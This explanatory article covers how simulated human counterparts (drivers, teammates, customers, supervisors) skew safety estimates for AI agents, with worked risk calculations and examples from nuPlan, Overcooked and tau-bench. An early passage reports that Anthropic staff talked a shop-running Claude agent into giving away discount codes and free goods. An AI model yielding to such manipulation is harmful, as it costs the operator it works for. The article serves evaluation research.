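# Modeling diverse human counterparts when testing AI agents in simulation

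## Human counterparts in simulated safety tests

Developers often test an AI agent in simulation before they let it deal with people. Programs in the simulation stand in for those people, such as other drivers for a driving system, a teammate for a game-playing agent, or customers for a service agent. The AI system whose safety the testers want to assess is the *agent under test*, a person it deals with in use is a *counterpart*, and a program that plays such a person in the simulation is a *counterpart model*. People vary more than most counterpart models do, both from one person to the next and from hour to hour, so an agent can score well in a test that leaves out human behavior that would make it fail.

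*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early example, gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. The agent ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a daily fee. A formula determined what customers bought, so they could not ask for a discount. For each product, a language model supplied a reference price, a normal sales volume and a measure of how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusted each day's sales for the weekday, month and weather. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best, with a higher average net worth than the one person who tried the task, although some of its runs collapsed.

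Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, then opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Backlund recalled on the Latent Space podcast episode *Reality* that the team reused almost the same code but replaced the simulated parts, such as the sales. The customers were now Anthropic employees, who could message the agent on the office chat. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), they talked it into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. Backlund said that "humans are just out of distribution," meaning that they fall outside the cases the simulation had covered.

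The comparison is not clean because the model and the setting changed along with the customers, and Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too generous. But the simulation could not have exposed that weakness, because none of its customers could exploit it. The shop has since improved a great deal. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes newer models that handled good-faith business well but still fell for the tricks of staff who set out to fool them. By June 2026, Petersson was telling Fortune (2026) that humans could probably not do much better. According to Epoch AI, the second version of the simulated test includes adversarial suppliers.

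### Why testers simulate people

Real customers found the weakness quickly, but developers still use simulated ones, partly because hiring people is expensive. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 customer-service tasks, and this covered only one agent. A developer who changes the agent every week cannot hire that many people each time. In other settings, real people could get hurt, so nobody should, for example, test whether an unproven driving system brakes by sending it toward a pedestrian.

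Simulation also lets testers repeat an encounter exactly, which they can't do with human participants, who remember the first run. Testers can restore the same junction at the same second, change only the agent and see what happens.

Rare harms are hard to find in trials with people. If an agent does something dangerous in one encounter out of 100,000, a trial with 451 people, one encounter each, has less than a one-in-200 chance of showing the problem. Yet the same agent would cause the harm about ten times in a million conversations. A simulator can run those million conversations in advance, but it will reveal the harm only if some counterpart model does what people do to trigger it.

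### Whether the counterparts react

In *closed-loop simulation*, the agent's actions change what happens next. If a simulated car pulls out, it has to deal with the consequences from its new position. In open-loop testing, by contrast, the tester compares each action the agent proposes with what a recorded person did, then continues the recording.

In *log replay*, simulated counterparts repeat recorded movements whatever the agent does. These movements come from real people and reflect their variety, but they can become unrealistic when the agent departs from the recording. If the agent brakes where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind keeps going and hits it. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) attributes most of the interruptions in such simulations to traffic that cannot react. Replay fails even sooner in a conversation, since a recorded customer's second message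 may answer a question the agent never asked.

Testers often combine the two in driving simulations. The agent's car moves freely through traffic replayed from a log, so the loop is closed for the car, but the people around it don't react to what it does.

### Three testbeds

nuPlan tests a planner, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go next. The driverless-car company Motional built it from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, set out how it works. Each run starts from a recorded scene. The planner proposes a path, a controller turns the path into motion that a real car could perform, and the scene moves on. In one closed-loop mode all the other road users replay the log. In another, the surrounding vehicles respond: each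 follows the center of its lane and sets its speed by one formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, which takes account of the gap to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists replay the log in both modes, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behavior "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The people whom a car can most easily hurt are thus the ones who never react to it. The score for a run multiplies two things. Serious faults can cut it to zero: a collision for which the planner is to blame, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic, or getting nowhere. What remains is a weighted average, in which time to collision and progress along the route count for most, the speed limit for slightly less and the passengers' comfort for least. The planner's final score is the plain average over all scenarios, however often drivers meet each kind on the road.

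*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tests AI agents in a two-player cooking game simplified from the commercial video game Overcooked. Two chefs share a small grid kitchen, and at each step a chef can move one square, wait, or use whatever is in front of them. Three onions in a pot turn into soup after 20 steps, and when either chef plates and serves the soup, both earn 20 points. A test game lasts 400 steps. Some kitchens are so cramped that the chefs mainly get in each other's way, and in another, neither chef can serve a dish alone. The agent under test controls one chef. The other can be controlled by a copy of the agent, as in *self-play*, where an agent trains with copies of itself, or by a *human proxy*, a model that learns from recordings of people and takes their place. For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded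 about 16 games between people, split the recordings in two, and fitted a model to each set to predict a player's next action from the state of the kitchen. The agent practiced with one model and was tested with the other. A person can also control a chef with the arrow keys and spacebar (*CooT*, 2025). The score is the pair's total points, and no separate score measures how the agent treated its partner.

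τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, developed at the customer-service AI company Sierra, tests an agent that serves the customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent has a policy document and a set of tools, which are functions that look up or change records in a database. A language model plays the customer. It works from a written instruction that the agent never sees, which gives the customer's identity, wishes and preferences, and it sees the conversation but not the agent's use of the tools. When the simulated customer sends a stop signal, the program compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent's messages contained any figures the customer needed. The agent gets 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that a 1 does not guarantee good conduct: an agent could issue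 the right refund without asking the customer to confirm it, which the policy forbids. The family has grown since. τ²-bench, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), adds technical-support tasks in which the simulated user can operate tools as well, and with τ³-bench Sierra added voice conversations and searches through company documents, and corrected some of the older tasks. The shop and the airline remain in use, for instance in the experiments of *ARGUS* (2026).

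### Three faults in counterpart models

Critics often call simulated people "unrealistic" without saying which of three different faults they mean. Fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Simulated counterparts may all behave alike. nuPlan's responsive cars start at different positions and speeds but then all follow one formula, and Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, object to their lack of diversity. If every simulated car keeps the mean following distance of real drivers, the average is correct but no car tailgates. Uniform traffic can also favor an agent that behaves similarly. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that a planner built on the Intelligent Driver Model may have an unfair advantage among cars that follow a similar rule. Harmless behavior can be missing too. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, noticed that agents trained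 for Overcooked could get stuck when a human player left plates on several counters, which the agents had apparently not encountered in training.

An *idealized counterpart* is a counterpart model that is more skilled, attentive, patient or cooperative than people are. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why this matters so much in cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's strongest reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help. The agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes a sensible partner and aims for an outcome worth 8 points to each of them. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result available. An agent that has practiced only with flawless partners has had no reason to guard against such mistakes.

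τ-bench's scoring method encourages the use of idealized customers. Its final check requires a single correct database state, so Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until it allowed only one outcome, for example by specifying which payment method the customer prefers. This makes scoring rely much less on noisy human judgment, but it also excludes undecided customers.

Finally, counterparts may vary in ways that people do not. Randomness is the easiest way to add variety, but a simulated chef who moves at random does not cook like a person, even though no two games are the same. One of the traffic models that Peng and colleagues compared produced paths nearly as varied as the recorded ones, but its cars left the drivable area far more often. An agent's failure against such traffic may not be evidence of how it would perform on real roads. Counterparts can also score high on diversity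 while lacking the kinds of variety that matter.

The faults also occur together in language models that play customers, which Zhou and colleagues describe as both too uniform in style and too cooperative. Giving each customer a different name, home town and hobby would vary their profiles but leave them just as patient.

### Differences between people and variation within a person

Realistic variety in human behavior comes in two forms. *Differences between people* are lasting, such as when one driver habitually keeps a longer gap to the car ahead than another does. *Variation within a person* happens over time, such as when someone's attention lapses at the end of a long shift.

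A single counterpart model can include both lasting traits and temporary states without labeling them. One instruction in τ-bench describes a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one, she wants whichever saves her the most money. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She would probably still be thrifty in her next conversation, but she might no longer be sad.

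Watching a partner helps an agent adapt to a consistent preference much more than to lapses of attention. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. One trained agent ignored this and spoiled the soup by adding onions. An agent that watched its partner could have noticed the preference within a minute and adapted. But an agent cannot know when a partner will look away at the wrong moment, so it has to leave some margin for this all the time.

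Repeating a test does not necessarily vary the customer. Yao and colleagues run the same τ-bench task several times and report the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. For each task, they estimate this chance from *c* successes in *n* attempts as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes, and then average over the tasks. Six successes in eight attempts give 15/28, or about 54 percent, for *k* = 2. The customer's instruction stays fixed, and only the wording of the conversation varies. The result measures how reliably the agent serves one customer who phrases things slightly differently each time. It provides little evidence of how the agent would handle a less patient customer who wanted the same thing.

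Recorded data can also blur the distinction between a few drivers who are always risky and many who are occasionally risky. If one driver in 100 always tailgates on one road, and every driver tailgates 1% of the time on another, a snapshot of the gaps between cars could look identical on both. But a car with the constant tailgater behind it stays in danger for as long as the two travel together, while on the second road the danger comes and goes. To tell the roads apart, a tester needs to observe the same drivers repeatedly, which isn't possible with a sensor that records each passing car for only a few seconds.

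## How missing human differences change a safety estimate

How often an agent fails in use depends on whom it meets and how well it copes with each of them. Suppose a tester sorts counterparts into kinds. The *population weight* of a kind, written *w*, is the share of real encounters that people of that kind account for, and *f* is the agent's failure rate with them. The overall risk *R*, the chance that an encounter picked at random ends in failure, is a weighted sum:

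*R* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

The weights are based on the number of encounters, so a customer who writes in every day gets about thirty times the weight of one who writes once a month.

In an invented example, a service agent deals with clear, terse and hostile users. The simulator imitates each kind perfectly, so the agent fails as often with simulated users of each kind as with real ones, but the simulator produces too many clear users.

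| Kind of user | Share of real encounters | Share in the simulator | Failure rate | Adds to true risk | Adds to simulated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 85% | 1% | 0.60 points | 0.85 points |
| Terse | 30% | 14% | 5% | 1.50 points | 0.70 points |
| Hostile | 10% | 1% | 30% | 3.00 points | 0.30 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 5.10% | 1.85% |

The tester reports a risk of 1.85% when the true figure is 5.1%, because the simulator rarely produces hostile users, who account for a tenth of real encounters and nearly 60% of the failures. Running the simulator for longer does not correct the error. After 10,000 simulated encounters, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 2.1%, which looks precise but excludes the true value.

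If the tester labeled each simulated user by kind, the estimate is easy to correct. About 100 of the 10,000 encounters involved hostile users, enough to show that the agent fails with roughly 30% of them, so the tester can recompute the sum with the real weights. But the tester has to know those weights, and reweighting can't account for a kind of user that the simulator never produces.

The right weights can still give a wrong answer. Suppose the simulated hostile users grumble but give in at the first refusal, so that the agent fails with only 5% of them. With the real weights, the estimate is then 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.6%, about half the truth. In general, if the simulator produces the kinds in shares *v*, and the agent fails with the simulated versions at rates *g*, the error has two parts:

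simulated risk − true risk = Σ (*v* − *w*)*f* + Σ *v*(*g* − *f*)

The sum containing *v* − *w* comes from simulating the wrong mix of people, and the sum containing *g* − *f* comes from simulated people who do not behave like the type of person they represent.

Language models seem to be especially poor at reproducing the mix of human responses. *Wrong Together* (2026) compares the answers of models playing survey respondents with those of real people in international surveys. Where the data could settle the matter, the models' distribution of answers was invalid in 94% of cases, their average was invalid in 65%, and they were wrong about direction in 39%. Answering a survey is very different from arguing with a service agent, but a tester who takes population weights from the mix a language model produces is relying on it for the kind of quantity that models in this study got wrong most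 often.

Risk in real use can be as uneven as in the invented example. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied a tool that warns people of risks while they talk to a chatbot. Conversations about physical health made up less than 6% of the sample, but the tool flagged 68.8% of the turns in them, nearly always because of reliance on the chatbot in health or legal matters. In conversations about financial advice, it flagged 57.8% of turns. A flag marks a possible problem that may not lead to harm, so these are not strictly failure rates. A simulator whose users ask only about recipes and homework would show little of this risk.

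When a simulator leaves out a group, the estimate is off by the group's weight times the difference between its failure rate and everyone else's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that, among Americans aged 18 to 34, an agent succeeded 49.2% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 41.0% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the second group made up a fifth of these users (an invented share), a test without them would overstate the agent's overall success rate by 1.6 points. Few people would notice an error that small, but the test would overstate the agent's success with the missing speakers by about 8 points.

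A safety estimate can also go out of date because the weights change, even if the agent and everyone's habits stay the same. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 63 people in a driving simulator and raised the chance that a newly generated vehicle was an automated truck from 20% to 80%. The share of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mix of vehicles. Drivers spent 48% of their following time behind a truck instead of 8%, and they kept gaps that short for only 13.2% of the time behind trucks, compared with 28.3% behind cars. If those two rates are held fixed, the weighted sum falls from about 27% to 21%, so the new mix explains roughly six of the ten percentage points. The rest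 could be chance, since neither rate changed significantly.

### Why an average person is a poor test

A safety estimate can be wrong if testers who cannot model many kinds of people instead build one counterpart with average traits. For example, suppose two cars travel at the same speed, and the leader brakes to a stop. If the follower brakes equally hard, both cars need the same braking distance, but the follower continues at full speed until its driver reacts. The time gap is how long the follower would take, at that speed, to cover the space between the cars. So the follower hits the leader only if its driver's reaction time exceeds the time gap.

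In another example with invented numbers, the gap is 1.5 seconds and the average reaction time is 1.0 second. A simulated driver with the average reaction time never crashes, however many times the tester repeats the maneuver. But if 90% of drivers react in 0.9 seconds and 10% in 1.9 seconds, one driver in ten crashes, even though the average is still 1.0 second.

With a shorter gap of 0.95 seconds, the average driver crashes every time, while nine in ten of the varied drivers still stop. So a test on an average person can overstate the risk as well as understate it.

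A real follower can often brake harder than the leader, which saves that driver but leaves less room for the next one. Brill (1972), in *A Car-Following Model Relating Reaction Times and Temporal Headways to Accident Frequency*, followed this along a line of cars. *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* (2021) sets out the resulting condition for cars that all start at speed *v*. If *r* is a driver's reaction time and *h* the time gap, the first crash happens at the car where the running sum of *r* − *h*, counted from the front, exceeds a critical time:

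critical time = *v*(*a*max − *a*₀) / (2 *a*₀ *a*max)

Here *a*₀ is how hard the first car brakes and *a*max is the hardest braking a car can manage. At 30 meters per second, with *a*₀ at 4 and *a*max at 8 meters per second squared, the critical time is 1.875 seconds. With gaps of 1.5 seconds, each slow driver from the example adds 0.4 seconds to the sum and each quick one subtracts 0.6. One slow driver doesn't cause a crash, but if the first five followers are all slow, the sum reaches 2.0 seconds and the fifth one crashes. In a line of average drivers, the sum drops by half a second with every car and nobody crashes. Small changes in mean reaction time matter a good deal in this model, since Brill showed that adding a fixed amount to the mean multiplies the probability of a collision.

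The model fits film of real traffic fairly well. *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* describes a test on 51 waves of braking cars on a Minneapolis freeway, using a version of the condition that allows for different speeds. None of the 35 waves that ended without incident met the condition. Three of the five that ended in a crash did, and all 11 in which a driver swerved out of the lane would have met it if the driver had stayed. In the other two crashes, one driver had suddenly changed lanes and the other, apparently distracted, never reacted.

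The general rule behind the example is *Jensen's inequality*. Let *x* be some trait and *f*(*x*) the agent's failure rate with people who have that much of it. If the curve of *f* bends upward, so that each further step in *x* adds more to the failure rate than the last, the average failure rate across people is higher than the failure rate with a person who has the average *x*. If the curve bends downward, the average failure rate is lower. In *The fallacy of the average* (2017), the biologist Denny approximates this difference as half the second derivative of *f* at the mean, times the variance of *x*.

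Suppose an agent's failure rate rises with the square of the user's impatience, *f*(*x*) = *x*²/200, where *x* runs from 0 to 10. Half the users score 2 and half score 6, so the agent fails 2% of the time with the first group and 18% with the second, or 10% overall. With an average user, who scores 4, it fails 8% of the time. Half the second derivative (0.01) times the variance (4) is 0.02, so the approximation gives the missing two percentage points exactly.

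The formula is exact only for quadratic curves like this one. In the braking example, the curve is a step that is flat at 1.0 second. Its second derivative there is zero, so the formula gives an error of zero, although the real error is ten points. For such cases, Denny recommends using a computer to draw many values of *x* from the real distribution, calculate *f* for each, and average the results. A simulator with varied counterparts does the same thing.

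The inequality has no effect when the failure rate follows a straight line across the whole range of people the agent will meet, and very little when people barely differ. At a gap of 2.0 seconds, for example, both the quick and the slow drivers stop in time, so a test on the average driver correctly gives a failure rate of zero. With two traits, a test on the average person can be wrong even if the failure rate follows a straight line in each trait. If the failure rate depends on a user's haste multiplied by their inexperience, the tester also needs to know how often the same person has both.

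How much variety lowers an agent's performance depends partly on how specialized the agent is. Denny compares two imaginary animals at an average temperature of 30°C. When the temperature swings by three degrees either way, an animal that tolerates a wide range loses 6% of its performance, and a specialist loses 30%. An agent that developers have tuned to one typical customer is like the specialist.

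Averaging within groups can still hide differences among the people in each group. *Variability Matters* (Wensink, Ahrenfeldt and Möller, 2020) cites studies from Sweden, Finland and Denmark in which people of higher socioeconomic status drink more on average, but people of lower status are more common among both abstainers and heavy drinkers. A developer who tested a health chatbot on the average drinker of each group would wrongly conclude that heavy drinking was mainly a problem among the well-off.

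### Who gets hurt over many encounters

The overall risk *R* describes a single encounter, but most people will meet an agent more than once. If every encounter carries the same independent risk *p*, a person's chance of being harmed at least once in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per encounter, that chance is about 63% after 100 encounters.

Now suppose that 5% of people face a 20% risk in each encounter and everyone else faces none. The average risk is still 1% per encounter, but after 100 encounters each, the agent has harmed only about 5% of people: practically everyone in the vulnerable group and nobody else. Among 1,000 people, both populations have about 1,000 failures, but these affect some 630 people in the uniform population, mostly once or twice each, and only 50 in the divided one, about 20 times each.

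A test that draws a new simulated person for every encounter gives 1% in both cases. To distinguish the cases, testers need to keep the same simulated people across many encounters and count how many the agent harms.

Data on HIV show that assuming a constant risk per contact can produce large errors. *The Rise and Fall of HIV in High-Prevalence Countries* (Nagelkerke, Arora and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 563 heterosexual partners of infected people. The risk of transmission was 10% for those with fewer than ten unprotected contacts and only 23% after 2,000. If a constant risk per contact produced 10% after ten contacts, practically everyone would be infected by 2,000. One explanation is that people differ in susceptibility, so the most susceptible are infected early and those who remain are harder to infect. The paper also discusses acquired immunity and higher infectiousness soon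 after infection, and the data do not show which explanation is right.

The same authors warn that researchers who model a constant risk per contact will attribute a fall in infections to changed behavior, even though part of the fall may have happened without it. Developers could make a similar mistake after releasing an agent. If complaints decline, the agent may have improved, or the people it served worst may have stopped using it.

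Real populations probably lie between the uniform and the divided case, and where they lie depends on the time span. Chen and colleagues found that, in close following, only 16% of the variation in preferred time gap was between drivers, while 29% was between different drives by the same person and 55% was between stretches of a single drive. The last figure is inflated because short stretches are hard to measure. Over whole drives, lasting differences between people accounted for more than half of the variation in the main driving measures. Habitual tailgaters are easier to identify over weeks of driving than from a single moment.

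Successive moments in a conversation are not independent either. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026) covers 810 simulated conversations, in which the chatbots' concerning behavior increased as the conversations went on. Some conversations stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some turned bad early and stayed bad, and some recovered. The users were simulated, so the frequencies may not carry over to real patients. But a tester who applied the formula for repeated exposure to the risk of an opening reply would underestimate the danger of a long conversation.

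### Groups the sample misses

A small set of personas (written descriptions that tell a language model whom to play) can miss some kinds of people even if the simulator produces every kind in the right proportion. If a group makes up 2% of encounters, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that 100 personas drawn at random will include no one from it. Getting that chance below 5% takes 149 personas. On average, a sample of that size contains only about three members of the group, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

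A few successful runs with a group are weak evidence that the agent rarely fails with that group. If the agent fails at rate *f*, it passes *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *f* gives the upper 95% bound on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After ten clean runs the bound is about 26%, so the agent could still fail with one in four people in the group. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs. If the group makes up 2% of the population and the tester samples people at random, collecting that many runs takes about 15,000 encounters.

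Ten clean runs limit the estimate of overall risk more tightly than the estimate of the group's failure rate. At a weight of 2%, a failure rate of 26% in the group adds only about half a percentage point to *R*. A tester who needs only the overall figure may accept this, but people in the group would have reason to object because they could still face the 26% failure rate.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the group. Ten conversations with one persona, like the repeated attempts in τ-bench, sample only one member of the group.

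The usual remedy is to oversample small groups and then weight the results. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, took the first step with real users. They searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence, and found that a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the strongest cues. A random sample would have included few of these people, so the researchers tracked both randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode and anyone who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on a given day. This method works only when researchers already suspect which group matters. Here they assumed that heavy use and emotional use go together, and a lonely person who wrote twice a week would not have entered the heavy-use group.

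### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

A simulation overstates an agent's safety if it includes too many of the people the agent handles well, or makes difficult people easier to deal with than they are. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared conversations from 24 simulated users, each built on a language model, with thousands of real ones about coding and writing. A simulator has *low recall* if it leaves out things that real users do, and *low precision* if it adds things that real users rarely do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two closest matches to real users on coding, left out terse messages and curt commands and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. If an agent struggles with terse users, both faults make its estimated failure rate too low, and agents tend to succeed more often with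 simulated customers than with real ones.

Low recall can also make an agent look worse than it is. For example, a simulator that leaves out experts who specify exactly what they want has removed some of the easiest users. Low precision can likewise make the estimate too high or too low, because the invented behavior may be friendlier than anything people do or far more confusing.

Traffic simulations can be too pessimistic in several ways. Log replay produces rear-end collisions that a real driver would have avoided. Closed-loop models can have a similar fault. Chen and colleagues mention an experiment in which four car-following models, fitted to drivers' routine behavior, all braked less hard in an emergency than the drivers did. The slow drivers in the braking example may also be unrealistically slow. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) analyzed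 recordings of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes. They found that drivers typically braked within a second of the danger becoming visually urgent, and sooner when it was more urgent. A simulated driver with a fixed reaction time of 1.9 seconds will hit cars that an attentive person would avoid. A driver who is looking at a phone may react that late, so the simulator needs a realistic frequency of glances away from the road.

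Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the simulator with too few hostile users also made its terse users so cryptic that the agent failed with 28% of them instead of 5%, the reported risk would be 0.85 + 3.92 + 0.30 = 5.07%. This would match the true risk of about 5.1%, but only by accident. The developer would then work on the agent's handling of short messages, even though most of the real failures come from hostile users. The errors would also no longer cancel when the next agent was tested.

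Agreement between simulators is weak evidence that a safety estimate is accurate. Mehri and colleagues found that many of their 24 simulated users behaved much like one another but clearly differed from real people, so a second simulator may repeat the first one's error.

### When the worse agent looks better

Developers often use a simulation only to choose between two agents, but its errors can affect one agent more than the other. Agent A is the one from the first example. Agent B, also invented, does slightly worse than A with clear users and much better with hostile ones.

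| | Clear | Terse | Hostile | Simulated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 5% | 30% | 1.85% | 5.1% |
| Agent B | 2% | 4% | 10% | 2.36% | 3.4% |

Agent A looks safer in the simulator, but B is safer in use. A developer who kept whichever agent scored better would discard B and, over many rounds, select for agents that handle clear users better and hostile users worse. Driving planners have similarly changed rank when testers replaced the simulated traffic.

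A wrong mix of simulated users can reverse the ranking of two agents only if each agent does better than the other with at least one kind of user. If B failed less often than A with every kind, it would rank higher whatever the mix. Testers therefore have a reason to publish failure rates for each kind of user alongside the total. These rates help only with errors in the mix, because a simulator that misrepresents how hostile users behave can still make the wrong agent look better with them.

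When each agent is safer with some types of user, the tester can calculate how much the weight given to each type matters. If clear users stay twice as common as terse ones, B becomes the safer choice once hostile users exceed about 1.6% of encounters. The tester can then choose B without knowing whether the real share is 5% or 15%, as long as it is clearly above 2%.

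## Deciding which people the test must include

Choosing which people to simulate starts with the claim the test has to support. A tester choosing between two agents may need only a rough estimate of how many users are hostile, but one publishing a harm rate needs to know the actual proportion.

| Claim | People the simulation needs |
|---|---|
| The agent causes harm in 0.2% of encounters | Every kind of person, in realistic proportions |
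| Its harm rate is below 1% in every group | Enough people from each group, however small the group |
| A thorough search found these failures | Extreme and unusual people |
| The new version is safer than the old one | The same people for both versions |

A large set of personas can still have unrealistic proportions. *PersonaFactory* (2026) offers 743,010 personas from 177 countries, but they are younger, better educated and more comfortable with digital technology than the general population. The set is also balanced by design across four attitudes to AI (pragmatic, skeptical, enthusiastic and naive), with about a quarter of the personas in each group. This helps testers compare the groups, but a plain average over the set gives naive users about a quarter of the weight, whatever their share of real users.

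A claim about every group requires 299 clean runs for each group, whether it makes up 30% of users or 0.3%. Ten groups therefore need nearly 3,000 runs.

A test meant to find failures needs people so rare that a realistic sample would nearly always leave them out. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue that rare users with extreme behavior often cause the critical failures, so a stress test should cover the whole range of people instead of matching how common each kind is. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that writes personas, and kept the versions whose personas gave the most widely spread answers to questionnaires. They compared 100 of the resulting personas with 1,000 real people on a personality test. The personas covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, and 98% of them fell within that range. A set based on US demographic statistics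 covered 51.5%.

Paglieri and colleagues add that a tester can later resample such a population to match any real proportions. Until then, failure counts from a skewed population don't measure how often the agent would cause harm in real use. *AgentWorld* (2026), for example, suggests stress tests with mostly impatient users. Importance sampling can convert the failure count from such a test into a real-world harm rate by weighting the deliberately oversampled cases.

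To compare two agents, the tester should give both the same simulated people and tasks. Suppose the old version fails with 50 of 500 users and the new one with 40. If each version had its own 500 users, the standard error of this two-point difference would be 1.8 points, so chance could easily explain it. If both versions are tested with the same users, the tester can set aside those with whom both succeeded and the 35 with whom both failed. That leaves 15 users with whom only the old version failed and 5 with whom only the new one did. The standard error is now 0.9 points, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time.

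### The counterpart's role

The tester next names the counterpart's role, which determines what the person can see, do and lose. A road user shares space with the agent, a teammate shares its goal, and a customer wants something from it. A person at risk, such as a pedestrian or a user in a mental health crisis, could be seriously harmed and may never have chosen to deal with the agent. A supervisor is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. One person can have two roles. For example, a programmer who uses a coding agent is both its customer and its supervisor.

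If a simulated supervisor catches every mistake, the agent will look safe however often it errs. Real supervisors catch far fewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with an automatic check, and the testers may have had less reason to read carefully because they were not working on their own projects.

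Which mistakes supervisors notice also depends on which part of the agent's work they see. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single commands, although some of those rejections may reflect a preference rather than an error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of the software practitioners surveyed check the result once the agent has finished, when it is too late to stop a deletion.

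Skill matters too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects the automatic checks missed. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People seldom suspected the defects they failed to fix. In 34 of these 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A simulated supervisor who asks for help whenever something is wrong would therefore be idealized.

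Supervisors' attention also changes during a session. The participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, a combination that a simulated supervisor with a single "vigilance" setting could not reproduce.

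Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that testers should assess the person and the AI together. If a person notices 80% of laboratory hazards, an AI assistant notices 70%, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If tiredness cuts the person's rate to 50%, that share rises to 15%. But misses are not independent when people defer to the AI, which Radpour calls the most dangerous case. A person who looked only where the assistant raised an alarm would catch none of the hazards it missed, so the pair would miss 30%. Testers who run the agent with a supervisor can measure how many hazards both miss without assuming independence.

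### Choosing the traits

Once the role is clear, the tester lists the traits that could change the outcome and writes down how each would change it. For example, "An impatient customer leaves out the order number, so the agent guesses" describes a step the tester can look for in a transcript, while "Impatient customers cause failures" is too vague.

Without this discipline, the list grows quickly. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes each simulated customer by 23 traits. Six are demographic or practical, such as age and device type. Twelve are behavioral, such as patience and emoji use, and five are emotional states, such as frustration. With three levels for each behavioral trait, those twelve alone give 3¹² = 531,441 combinations.

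A pilot test can shorten the list by varying one trait at a time with everything else fixed. Khedar and colleagues report that agents achieved the goal in 51.2% of conversations with a budget-conscious persona and 67.0% with the persona they served best. The two personas differ in many traits, so the result does not show which trait caused the gap.

Traits can also lower an agent's success rate by more in combination than the sum of their separate effects. When requests were simple, agents succeeded 72.1% of the time with a tech-savvy persona and 61.2% with an error-prone one, a gap of 11 points. When requests were vague, the rates were 54.8% and 36.5%, a gap of 18 points. Khedar and colleagues treat the effects of persona and wording as additive, but agents did about seven points worse with errorprone users who made vague requests than addition predicts. After varying traits one at a time,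 a tester should try the most harmful ones together.

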